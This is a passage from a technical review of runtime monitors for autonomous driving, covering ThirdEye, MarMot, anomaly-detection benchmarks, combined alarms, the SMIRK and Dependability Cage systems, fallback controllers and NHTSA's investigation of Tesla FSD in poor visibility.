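SelfOracle processes only the camera image, so it has no direct way to tell whether the steering network is any good. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, instead used attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the steering. If $f(x)$ is the steering angle for image $x$, the map is the average of the network's derivatives over 20 noisy copies of the image:

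$$h(x)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k),$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. A large value at a pixel means that a slight change there would alter the steering. The averaging is necessary because the derivative for a single image fluctuates sharply. In the paper's example of normal driving, the map is bright along the two edges of the lane. A few seconds before a failure, much of the brightness has moved to the background.

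ThirdEye reduces each map to one number by averaging the map's values, measuring how much the map has changed since the last frame, or using the reconstruction error of a VAE trained on maps from normal drives. The threshold comes from a gamma curve with a 5 percent false-alarm target, as in SelfOracle.

The test covered 349 failures of DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. About a third happened in bad weather. The rest happened in sunshine, with copies of DAVE-2 deliberately trained badly, for example with wrong steering labels or an unsuitable learning rate. The table gives detection rates three seconds before the failure, with precision in brackets. This version of ThirdEye scores the change between maps. The SelfOracle columns give results for the highest and the average reconstruction error within a one-second window.

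| Cause of failure | ThirdEye | SelfOracle, highest error | SelfOracle, average error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad weather with altered daylight | 100% (30%) | 77% (20%) | 68% (16%) |
| Bad weather in normal daylight | 94% (33%) | 93% (23%) | 72% (18%) |
| Badly trained network in sunshine | 100% (69%) | 54% (40%) | 3% (1%) |

In normal daylight, the two methods caught almost the same share of weather failures when SelfOracle used the highest error, but the difference was large for badly trained networks. In one run with such a network, the car missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score jumped a few seconds earlier, but SelfOracle's error passed the threshold only once the car had left the road and the camera showed an unfamiliar view.

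This may also explain why SelfOracle caught any of these failures. A badly steered car drifts towards the edge of the road, where the view gradually stops resembling the training images. SelfOracle's detection rate with the highest error rose from 54 percent three seconds before the failure to 97 percent one second before, when a car travelling at 30 mph is about 13 metres from leaving the road.

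Stocco and colleagues report that ThirdEye outperforms SelfOracle by 49 percent overall on the F3 score, which gives detection more weight than precision. That figure is probably too high. For weather with altered daylight, they give SelfOracle an F3 score of 33 percent, but its average precision of 23 percent and detection rate of 87 percent would produce about 68 percent. Averaging separate scores for each type of weather could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If SelfOracle's score were 68 percent, ThirdEye's overall advantage would shrink to about 25 percent.

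### Mirrored images and uncertainty estimates

A cheaper way to test the driving network is to give it a second version of the same image. If the network steers 5 degrees left at a bend, it should steer 5 degrees right when the image is mirrored. If it steers only 2 degrees right, the two answers disagree by 3 degrees. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, use this disagreement as an anomaly score:

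$$u=|s+s'|,$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the steering angles for the original and mirrored images, with left positive and right negative. Their monitor, MarMot, can also darken the image, change its contrast, blur it or add noise, none of which should change the steering much. Each check needs only one extra run of the steering network. However, as they acknowledge, passing the check doesn't prove that the steering is correct. A network that fails to react to an obstacle in both images would give consistent answers and still hit it.

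The MarMot study compared MarMot with SelfOracle and two methods that estimate the steering network's uncertainty. The first is an ensemble of ten steering networks trained from different random starting points, and its anomaly score is the standard deviation of their ten steering angles. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network 16 times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measures the spread in the same way. Both methods multiply the computation, which is a serious drawback on a vehicle computer.

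Most of the tests used a small four-wheeled robot that followed a track marked with coloured tape at up to 0.4 metres per second. The group altered its camera images with software in 104 runs, changed its surroundings in 18 (for example, by covering the tape, shining a torch or adding an obstacle) and gave it badly trained networks in 60. All these runs ended with the robot leaving the track. The group then repeated the comparison on recordings of DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. The table gives detection rates, with ranges where the robot's two circuits produced different results.

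| Monitor | Robot, altered images | Robot, altered surroundings | Robot, bad network | Simulator, weather and darkness | Simulator, bad network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MarMot, mirrored image | 35–65% | 44–56% | 100% | 54% | 43% |
| SelfOracle, VAE | 9–10% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 79% |
| SelfOracle, convolutional | 17–27% | 11–18% | 9–12% | 18% | 48% |
| Ensemble | 31–37% | 11% | 33–53% | 26% | 22% |
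| Monte Carlo dropout | 0% | 0% | 33–50% | 17% | 46% |

The VAE was the best of these monitors in the simulator and one of the worst on the robot. This may be because the simulator tests used the same track for training and testing, while the robot drove on circuits that were new to the VAE. A VAE that has memorised a track will reconstruct it very accurately, so any change in the weather stands out. On new circuits, even normal images may have high errors, which raises the threshold. Ayerdi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

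The VAE also had a false-alarm rate of 17 percent in the simulator on a normal drive from its training data, and the rate would probably be higher on a new drive. The mirrored-image check raised three false alarms in 65 normal laps with the robot, but its false-alarm rate in the simulator was 20 percent.

A lower threshold would not have made the VAE reliable on the robot. Its AUROC for altered images was 0.26 on one circuit and 0.52 on the other, no better than guessing. The low AUROC may be partly due to how the group scored the runs, since an alarm at any point in a recording counted. On the first circuit, normal recordings averaged 363 frames and those with altered images only 268, so the normal drives had more chances to produce a high score.

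On the robot, MarMot was better at detecting bad networks than outside disturbances. Ayerdi and colleagues suggest this is because it had less time to detect the disturbances. The robot left the track within five to seven seconds on average after a disturbance began, but could stay on it for 20 to 40 seconds with a bad network. Detection also depends on which image change MarMot uses. In the simulator, changing the contrast caught 88 percent of failures from bad networks but only 17 percent of those from weather and darkness. A developer would have to choose the change before knowing what kind of failure would occur.

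*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems Using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares how well Bayesian uncertainty methods, the family that includes Monte Carlo dropout, predict failures in simulation. Like ThirdEye and MarMot, these methods are limited by the need to run the driving network or access its internals. SelfOracle needs only the camera image, so it can monitor driving software from another company.

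### Unforeseen objects on the road

A car may also meet an object that nobody planned for, such as a sofa in its lane. The pretrained vision networks described earlier should in principle help, because they have already learned to represent many kinds of object. DeepRoad, an early monitor of this type, extracts features with the pretrained network VGG19, reduces them to three numbers and measures the distance to the closest training images. In the SelfOracle test, it caught fewer than half as many failures as the VAE and took 45 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 for the VAE. Stocco and Calzana had to rebuild DeepRoad from its description, so the original might have done better, but the result shows that pretrained features aren't enough on their own.

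Genilotti and colleagues tested eight newer methods in their 2026 benchmark, AD4AD. All eight use pretrained features but differ in how they detect anomalies. For instance, PatchCore stores typical patches of normal images and measures the distance to the nearest one, while FastFlow estimates how probable the features are. The test images came from AnoVox, a collection of scenes from the CARLA simulator in which unusual objects appear at critical points on the road. The version they used has 1,850 frames from ten scenes, and about 15 percent of the frames contain an anomaly.

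The table gives results with DeiT-Small, a mid-sized pretrained network. Pixel-level average precision measures how well each method locates the object in the image.

| Method | AUROC for whole images | F1 for whole images | Average precision for pixels | Time per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FastFlow | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 28 ms |
| Dinomaly | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 45 ms |
| PatchCore | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 35 ms |
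| PaDiM | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 1,200 ms |
| RD4AD | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 103 ms |
| STFPM | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 35 ms |
| CFA | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 32 ms |
| SuperSimpleNet | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 32 ms |

PatchCore recognised almost every image with an unusual object but could hardly locate the object. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to its memory, which stores what normal patches look like but not where in the image they belong. A car would need the location to steer around the object, though it might not if it brakes for any alarm. A smaller version of Dinomaly located objects as precisely as the version in the table, with an average precision of 0.66, and took 19 milliseconds on an Intel i5 computer.

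The choice of pretrained network can matter as much as the method. Switching to WideResNet, a larger network, raised CFA's image-level AUROC from 0.72 to 0.96 and its pixel-level average precision from 0.47 to 0.68. A method's results with one network are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with another.

The near-perfect scores for whole images warrant some caution. Fifteen percent of 1,850 frames is only about 270, and neighbouring frames from the same scene are probably very similar. Genilotti and colleagues don't say whether the training and test frames came from different scenes. They also calculated the F1 scores using the threshold that worked best on the test images, which requires knowing the anomalies in advance.

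Dinomaly tended to miss objects that were tiny or far away, and on curved roads it sometimes marked the wrong area. Missing such objects is a serious problem at high speed. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 83 metres to stop if it starts braking after one second and slows at 7 metres per second squared. If its camera shows an object one metre wide as 1,000 pixels across at a distance of one metre, a box half a metre wide would be only about six pixels across at 83 metres. Networks like DeiT-Small typically divide an image into patches 16 pixels wide, so the box would fill only a small part of one patch.

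### Evidence from real roads

All the failure-prediction results above come from a simulator or a robot on a taped track. Crashes do little harm in either setting, whereas a test on public roads would require driving a great many miles or letting cars crash. In defence of simulation, Stocco and Calzana cite research in which steering networks made similar errors on simulated and real images. That finding may not apply to autoencoders, whose errors depend heavily on textures and lighting. Some of the detectors described earlier transferred badly between simulated and real footage.

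Each collection of real photographs of unusual objects has gaps. According to Genilotti and colleagues, Lost and Found covers 42 types of small hazard but too few kinds of road. RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 contain only images with anomalies, so researchers can't use them to measure how often a monitor would raise an alarm on a normal road.

*Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (Le, Manhardt and colleagues, 2025) is a larger real-world study that used 100 hours of test drives on public roads in Europe. Its input was a short description of each six-second window, including the change in speed, the weather, the type of road, the quality of lane keeping and the time to a possible collision. It did not use camera images or an autoencoder. Dividing the change in speed by the starting speed makes it more informative, since a 20 km/h drop gives 0.1 when braking from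 200 km/h but 0.67 when braking from 30 km/h.

Their method, Deep Isolation Forest, transforms these values with 50 random neural networks and then splits the data at random until every window is on its own. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate. If a window needs $\bar h$ splits on average, its score is

$$s=2^{-\bar h/c},$$

where $c$ is about 10.2 for the samples of 256 windows that they used. A window that needs 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that needs only five scores about 0.71.

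The 100 hours had no labels, so Le and colleagues wrote rules to mark probable anomalies, such as extreme changes in speed, poor lane keeping in heavy rain, or heavy rain on a dry road. They conclude that the method finds rare and hazardous situations, but the rules use the same features as the detector. Agreement between the two therefore shows only that the detector finds unusual combinations of those features, which aren't necessarily dangerous. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the rules don't cover all the anomalies on real roads.

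One of the rules does show an advantage of monitoring perception outputs. If the perception software reports heavy rain on a dry road, it has probably made a mistake, and an autoencoder that receives only the camera image would have no basis for detecting the contradiction. But the detector depends on that software. If the software misses a car ahead, the time to collision will look safe.

### Whether unusual input is the right thing to detect

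Guérin and colleagues want to judge monitors by the errors they catch, because a system can handle some unfamiliar input safely and still fail on familiar input. Ferreira and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, repeat the argument in their survey.

The driving experiments support both parts of this objection. SelfOracle raised most of its alarms in weather that the cars drove through without failing, and cars controlled by ThirdEye's badly trained networks drove off the road in sunshine. Good networks also commonly make errors on familiar input. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best network on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, had an average overlap of 84.5 percent between the areas it marked and the correct ones, even though the images were of the same kind as its training data.

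A good reply to the objection is that an alarm can be correct even if the car drives safely, because it can show that the conditions are untested. Stocco and Calzana argue that a car must promptly detect "unexpected, untested execution contexts". "Untested" is the important word because a developer's evidence that a car is safe comes from the conditions in which it has driven. A million safe kilometres in sunshine are little evidence that the car is safe in snow, so an alarm in snow indicates that the developer's evidence no longer applies.

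Counting an alarm as correct only when a failure follows can also hide a serious risk. If a car has a 1 in 100 chance of crashing each time it drives through a snowstorm, about 99 of every 100 snowstorm alarms would count as false, although no developer would accept that risk. The same problem arose in the painted-road attacks described earlier, which did not always end in a crash.

However, the reply works only if the scenes the autoencoder flags as unfamiliar are those the engineers have not tested. Its scores depend on how closely images resemble its training data, whereas engineers plan tests around speeds, weather and manoeuvres. The autoencoder may therefore flag a new type of road sign that the car handles well, or miss a police officer's hand signal that nobody has tested. Developers could reduce this mismatch by training the autoencoder on the same drives they use as evidence of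 safety, but they would then have to check that conditions outside those drives produce high anomaly scores.

Even with a perfect match, a lack of evidence is a weak reason for an emergency stop, which can cause a rear-end collision. It is a better reason to slow down or save the recording for engineers. Developers should show that a monitor's alarms predict failures before letting it trigger hard braking. At the 5 percent setting, fewer than a third of the alarms from SelfOracle's VAE were correct, even on tracks where the cars crashed frequently.

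Ferreira and colleagues still see some use for the idea of unfamiliar input. They want developers to test a monitor separately against each kind of threat, because it may catch errors from one cause and miss those from another. In ThirdEye's results, SelfOracle with average errors caught 72 percent of the failures in bad weather under normal daylight three seconds ahead, but only 3 percent of those from badly trained networks. A single detection rate for all failures would have hidden this difference.

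## Combining the autoencoder with other safety monitors

Because a single monitor can miss whole kinds of failure, developers combine an autoencoder with other monitors, preferably ones that miss different failures. They also have to decide what the car does after an alarm. In one published system, an anomaly alarm blocks emergency braking, while in another it triggers emergency braking.

### What other monitors can detect

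Hardware diagnostics can reveal a frozen camera or a failing power supply even when each image looks normal. Comparing sensors can reveal that a normal-looking image is misleading. For example, an autoencoder may easily reconstruct a lifelike poster of a car, but lidar will measure a flat surface. Uncertainty estimates come from the driving network itself, so they can rise when that network handles an ordinary image badly, although the estimates discussed in the previous section missed many failures.

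Plausibility rules check the software's output. For example, a rule might reject the detection of a pedestrian floating several metres above the road. The monitor in *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) compares a driving model's planned path with the current navigation instruction, so it could catch a plan to turn left when the instruction is to turn right. An autoencoder that receives only camera images has no information about the planned path or the instruction.

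A check of the operational design domain compares the car's speed, position and surroundings with the domain's limits. If the limit is 70 km/h, a single image taken at 80 km/h looks much like one taken at 60, but the speedometer reading shows that the car is over the limit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check on whether a command would take the car into a restricted area or prevent it from completing its route.

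Some of these rules need no machine learning. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that must not hit people. Its monitor only has to compare the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle detected by a laser. On a road, this rule is too cautious because the laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow slightly. The monitor needs perception software to make that distinction, so it depends on the same software it is meant to check.

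Language models can assess what an unusual scene means. They are slow, however, so a faster monitor has to decide when to consult them.

### The arithmetic of combined alarms

Suppose an autoencoder has a detection rate of 77 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, close to the figures for SelfOracle's VAE. A second, invented monitor has rates of 60 and 2 percent. The car can respond when either monitor raises an alarm, or only when both do. If the monitors err independently, the detection rates are

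$$D_{\text{either}}=1-(1-0.77)(1-0.60)=0.908,\qquad D_{\text{both}}=0.77\times0.60=0.462.$$

The same formulas give the false-alarm rates. The last column of the table shows the precision if one time window in 1,000 comes before a failure.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Autoencoder alone | 77% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Second monitor alone | 60% | 2% | 2.9% |
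| Either alarms | 91% | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| Both alarm | 46% | 0.1% | 32% |

With three-second windows, accepting an alarm from either monitor produces about 83 false alarms an hour, while requiring both to agree produces about one. A car could therefore slow slightly when either monitor raises an alarm and brake hard only when both do.

These figures are too optimistic if the monitors tend to make mistakes at the same time. With a correlation $\rho$ between their alarms before failures, the detection rate for "both alarm" becomes

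$$D_{\text{both}}=D_1D_2+\rho\sqrt{D_1(1-D_1)\,D_2(1-D_2)},$$

and the rate for "either alarms" is $D_1+D_2-D_{\text{both}}$. At a correlation of 0.5, "either alarms" catches 80 percent of failures instead of 91, so the second monitor adds only about 3 percentage points. The same correlation between false alarms raises the rate for "both alarm" from 0.1 to 1.6 percent, and precision falls from 32 to about 3 percent.

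The monitors' errors are likely to be correlated. Two camera monitors will both miss a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and if they share training data that includes no tunnels, both may raise false alarms in one. If 20 percent of failures leave no trace in the data that either monitor receives, no combination of their alarms can reliably catch more than 80 percent. Multiplying their separately published error rates assumes that they fail independently, so developers have to run both monitors on the same recordings and count how often they fail together.

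### SMIRK: an anomaly blocks the brakes

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. SMIRK assists the driver, who stays in charge of the car. Its operational design domain is limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

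When radar detects an object, the software calculates the time to collision. If this is less than four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks the part of the image that contains the supposed pedestrian, and a rule engine then applies simple physical rules. The car brakes at full power only if the object passes every check. If the autoencoder's mean squared error exceeds 0.004, the car does not brake, and the driver must respond to whatever is ahead.

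This response follows from a hazard analysis. Missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing could both be fatal, but the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian and has almost no chance to counteract unneeded braking. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), which describes an earlier plan for SMIRK, identifies rear-end collisions as the danger of braking for nothing. That plan also had the system ask the driver to take over when an image looked highly anomalous.

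At first the autoencoder received the whole image. It responded to major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog but hardly to a strange object, because the background dominated the reconstruction error. The group therefore cut out the detected object and stretched it to the average proportions of a pedestrian. The autoencoder still could not reliably separate pedestrians from other objects at close range, so SMIRK skips this check within 10 metres. SMIRK never reconsiders an object it has rejected, so a single mistake can prevent it from braking for the rest of an encounter.

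The training images showed three computer-generated adults in casual or business clothes. For the final test, a separate team used a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker, as well as cubes and pyramids, for which the car should not brake. The table counts images of objects within 80 metres.

| Result | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developers' test, false detections | 444 | 13 |
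| Developers' test, missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 |
| Final test, false detections | 330 | 23 |
| Final test, missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

In the final test, the autoencoder removed every false detection of a cube or pyramid. The 23 false detections that remained were of real pedestrians whose position the detector had marked inaccurately, so braking for them would have been right. But the autoencoder also rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian. The road worker accounted for 2,546 of these, or 92 percent, presumably because his clothes differed from those in the training images. All the new misses occurred within 50 metres, a distance that a car at 70 km/h covers in 2.6 seconds.

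The autoencoder removed false detections in about 5 percent of the images of cubes and pyramids and caused missed detections in about 2 percent of the pedestrian images. The raw counts look worse for the autoencoder because there were about 26 times as many pedestrian images.

Borg and colleagues also published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. It follows AMLAS, a framework from the University of York for systems that use machine learning, and contains 34 items, from data requirements to test logs. The autoencoder supports the requirement that SMIRK reject objects unlike its training data. Adding it lowered the rate of false detections from 0.21 to 0.015 percent of images, below the limit of 0.1 percent. The share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres rose from 0.18 to 3.2 percent, still below the limit of 7 percent. Borg and colleagues therefore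 count both requirements as met, although nearly all the new misses involved one type of pedestrian.

Another requirement limits how often SMIRK may miss a pedestrian at least twice in a sequence of five frames. The written requirement allows this in 1 percent of sequences, but Borg and colleagues compare their results with a limit of 3 percent. With the autoencoder, the share was 2.3 percent, which meets the 3 percent limit but not the written one.

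### The Connected Dependability Cage: an anomaly stops the car

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. One monitor compares the objects detected by a camera-based network with those detected by a lidar-based network. It considers only objects inside a zone around the car, so a disagreement about a distant parked car causes no alarm. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. The monitor raises an alarm if the two networks differ about an object's type, distance or size by more than the limits set by a hazard analysis.

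For the test, the group stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera-based network classified it as a truck, the lidar-based network found no vehicle, and the test car made an emergency stop. In the full design, a vote excludes any network that disagrees with the majority. The test car had only two networks, so it could detect a disagreement but not settle it by majority vote.

The other monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. In a test where a person lay on the ground in the car's path, this monitor raised an alarm, the car made an emergency stop and the system recorded the scene. The group retrained the perception software with the recording and repeated the test, this time with no alarm or emergency stop.

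That second result doesn't establish that the car was safe. Without an alarm, the car's ordinary perception and planning software had to keep it from driving over the person, and Aslam and colleagues do not report whether it did. They also repeated much the same scene, so the result doesn't show that the software would recognise another person lying on another road.

Aslam and colleagues also don't specify which anomaly detector ran in the car. They mention autoencoders, citing Rausch and colleagues, and a method called GANomaly. GANomaly contains an autoencoder and trains it against a second network that learns to tell real images from rebuilt ones. It then encodes the rebuilt image and uses the distance between that code and the original image's code as the anomaly score.

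*Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (Habib, Cho and colleagues, 2023), a study from the same institute, had tested GANomaly on real street scenes with poor results. The group trained it on 6,239 images without riders, trains, motorcycles or bicycles, yet it reconstructed a motorcycle just as accurately as the rest of the scene. One version of the anomaly score flagged only 3 of 957 images containing these objects, and another did no better than guessing. A further attempt reached 96.3 percent accuracy, but only because the group rescaled the scores of normal and unfamiliar images separately, which requires knowing in advance which images are unfamiliar.

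This was a hard test because many of the objects were tiny or hidden. A person lying directly in front of a car would fill more of the image than they did. But two staged scenes provide little evidence of how often either monitor would miss a danger or stop the car unnecessarily, and Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative.

### Why the same alarm leads to opposite actions

In both SMIRK and the Dependability Cage, an alarm takes control away from the perception software. In SMIRK, a person drives and the software can only brake, so the alarm blocks automatic braking and the car keeps moving under the driver's control. The Dependability Cage is for cars that drive themselves. The car stops after an alarm because continuing would mean relying on perception software that may be wrong.

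A simple calculation shows when braking is the better response. Let $q$ be the probability that an alarm concerns something the car must not hit. Let $H$ be the harm of failing to brake for it, measured in units of the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is better if

$$qH>1-q,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{1}{1+H}.$$

Yuhas and Easwaran's severity weights, described earlier, correspond to $H=3$, so a driverless car should brake if $q$ is above 25 percent. If a driver would avoid nine out of ten of these collisions, $H$ falls to 0.3 and the car should brake only if $q$ is above 77 percent. If the driver would avoid 99 out of 100, the threshold rises to 97 percent.

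In SMIRK's final test, about 90 percent of the detections that the autoencoder rejected were real pedestrians. By this calculation, blocking automatic braking would make sense only with a very attentive driver. But that share depends on the mix of images in the test. With as many harmless objects as pedestrians, it would have been about 26 percent, and blocking automatic braking would have made sense even with a less attentive driver. So developers need to know how often each kind of object appears on the roads where the system will operate.

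SMIRK's response endangers pedestrians who look unusual, especially if the driver has come to rely on the system. An emergency stop instead endangers the people in the car and those behind it, and may leave the car in a tunnel or on a railway crossing.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Instead of stopping or carrying on unchanged, a vehicle can switch to simpler software and keep driving. In the Simplex design, the vehicle normally runs on a high-performance controller that engineers don't fully trust, and a monitor determines when to switch to a simpler, safe one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

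The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still avoid harm. Suppose the controller can only brake in a straight line at 7 metres per second squared and needs half a second to start. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 metres before the brakes act and another 14 while braking, so the monitor must switch while at least 21 metres of road are clear. It can check this from the car's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. An autoencoder's score can indicate that the perception software may be unreliable, but it doesn't include that distance, so a separate check has to establish whether enough room remains.

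The simple fallback controller also needs trustworthy information. If an alarm means that the camera is blind, a fallback that depends on the same camera is useless. In *Causal Scene Narration*, the rule-based fallback runs in the CARLA simulator and receives the exact positions of all other road users, which no real car can have.

The Dependability Cage is meant to avoid this problem by switching to a second perception system that uses lidar and no machine learning. It clusters the lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the switch. A person lying on the road may not fit the cylinder, so the fallback could have trouble with the same scene that triggered their alarm.

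The right fallback also depends on the cause of the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a backup sensor can replace a failed one but doesn't help with a familiar object in an unfamiliar state, such as an overturned truck. If the object fits none of the software's categories, they advise against any response that relies on classifying it better. The vehicle can slow down and keep clear of the object without identifying it.

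### Graded responses and the return to normal driving

Hussain and colleagues made the strength of DeepGuard's response to an alarm depend on the size of the reconstruction error.

| Reconstruction error | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.050 to 0.055 | None, in case the disturbance passes |
| 0.055 to 0.059 | Warning to the driver |
| 0.059 to 0.069 | Warning and lower speed |
| 0.069 or more | Emergency braking, then handover to the driver |

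The top level starts at an error of 0.069 because most of the crashes in the simulations happened above it. These limits apply only to the autoencoder tested. The error measures how unfamiliar a scene is, which may have little to do with how urgently the car must act. An odd but harmless building could produce a larger error than a child stepping off the kerb. A graded response should therefore also consider the car's speed and the time to a possible collision.

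A driver needs time to take over. DeepGuard stops the car before handing over control, so the driver doesn't have to work out what is happening at full speed. SMIRK begins its checks less than four seconds before a collision, which would leave little time to ask the driver to take over. If there is no driver, a remote operator can help. The Dependability Cage connects the car to a control centre, where an operator can change its driving mode, stop it or drive it remotely.

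The monitor needs a separate rule for returning to normal driving. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the high-performance controller takes over again only when the system is safe and stable. If the monitor switched back as soon as the reconstruction error fell below the alarm threshold, an error hovering around that threshold would make the car alternate between two controllers. Developers can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for switching back and adding a waiting time. With an alarm threshold of 0.056, for example, the car might resume normal driving only after the error has stayed below 0.045 for ten seconds. Even then, the problem may remain, because a darkening image can also lower the error.

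Other systems use a separate check to decide when normal driving can resume. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that plans recovery manoeuvres and checks them before the car carries them out. After each manoeuvre, the software checks the normal planner's proposals again. If one passes, normal driving resumes; otherwise, the software plans another recovery. If it finds no acceptable path, the car brakes, although braking does not have to pass the same check. In DeepGuard, the driver has to bring the car to a safe place before it drives itself again. In the Dependability Cage, a remote operator who has taken control has to confirm the return to autonomous driving.

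### Asking a language model whether an anomaly matters

Many alarms are caused by harmless things, like the speed-limit sign that triggered Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use a fast detector to raise the alarm and a slower language model to assess whether the anomaly is dangerous. For instance, the language model might recognise that a traffic light on the back of a truck is cargo, although it looks like any other traffic light.

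Their fast detector turns a written description of the scene into a list of numbers, $e_t$, and compares it with the lists $e_i$ for normal scenes. The anomaly score is

$$s=-\max_i\frac{e_i^{\top}e_t}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_t\|},$$

so it is high if no normal scene resembles the current one. The threshold is the score that 95 percent of normal scenes stay below. An autoencoder could take the detector's place, since the method works with any score that the computer can calculate within one control step.

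After an alarm, the language model receives the description and chooses between continuing normally and one of several fallbacks. To keep every fallback available in the meantime, the planner calculates a path for each one and requires all the paths to begin with the same control commands for $K$ steps, where $K$ is the longest time the language model may take. For example, a car that could either stop in its lane or pull onto the shoulder might begin both plans by braking gently in its lane. If the language model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the vehicle returns to its normal plan.

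In 500 simulated scenarios with a delivery drone, this planner always reached the landing area that the language model had chosen. A planner that ignored the model's response time succeeded in 23 percent of cases, and one that began planning only after detecting a danger succeeded in 15 percent. These figures measure the planning, not the quality of the language model's choices. To test the choices, the group gave GPT-4 written descriptions of anomalies that an air taxi might meet. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it chose a fallback for 89 percent of the dangerous anomalies and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Without that reasoning, it did so for 65 and 6 percent.

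The drone simulation assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds, but in the group's measurements GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 averaged 18.9. At 50 km/h, a car travels 43 metres in 3.1 seconds and 262 metres in 18.9. Current language models are probably faster and more accurate, but a poor mobile connection can still delay an answer from a remote computer. If the answer takes longer than $K$ steps, the planner no longer guarantees that the chosen fallback is possible.

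The language model can also miss the same things as the perception software. In the group's tests with a real drone, an object detector produced the scene descriptions. If an object detector misses an object, the descriptions leave it out, and neither the fast detector nor the language model can respond to it.

### Evidence that alarms prevented collisions

Few tests connect a monitor's alarms to the brakes and count the collisions. DeepGuard's 89 percent success rate, mentioned earlier, covers only the failures it predicted. If the same rate applies with the DAVE-2 steering network, DeepGuard prevented about 74 percent of all failures there, counting the ones it missed. Slowing down also makes many crashes less likely, regardless of how accurate the alarm is. A car that drove slowly in all rain, snow and fog might have avoided many of the same crashes, and a comparison with such a car would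 show how much the autoencoder contributed.

Borg and colleagues ran SMIRK through 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian on a collision course. It braked at the first possible frame each time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which hit her at almost its original speed of 58 km/h. SMIRK never braked in the 13 encounters with harmless objects, and the results held when the group repeated all 38 encounters with small random changes.

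In the encounters with pedestrians, the radar and the pedestrian detector prevented the collisions, and the autoencoder only had to avoid interfering. Only four of the 25 encounters involved the road worker. The autoencoder had wrongly rejected about 4 percent of his images in the final test, so this problem could easily fail to appear in four encounters. Running many more encounters with and without the autoencoder would show how many unnecessary stops it prevents and how many collisions with pedestrians it causes.

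## What regulators and safety standards require of degradation monitoring

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's cars recognise in time that their cameras can't see the road properly. The agency's published documents show in unusual detail how a regulator examines a degradation monitor. Industry standards and UN rules set requirements for faults, unknown conditions and fallbacks, but none requires an autoencoder.

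### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must supervise it. It detects the road ahead using only cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). One of these crashes killed a pedestrian in November 2023. She had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier crash in sun glare, according to *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

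On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles. In 2024 the alleged defect was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) narrows it to a failure of the monitor itself, the "degradation detection system", to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

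In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A test that checked only whether an alert occurred would count the last-moment alerts as successes.

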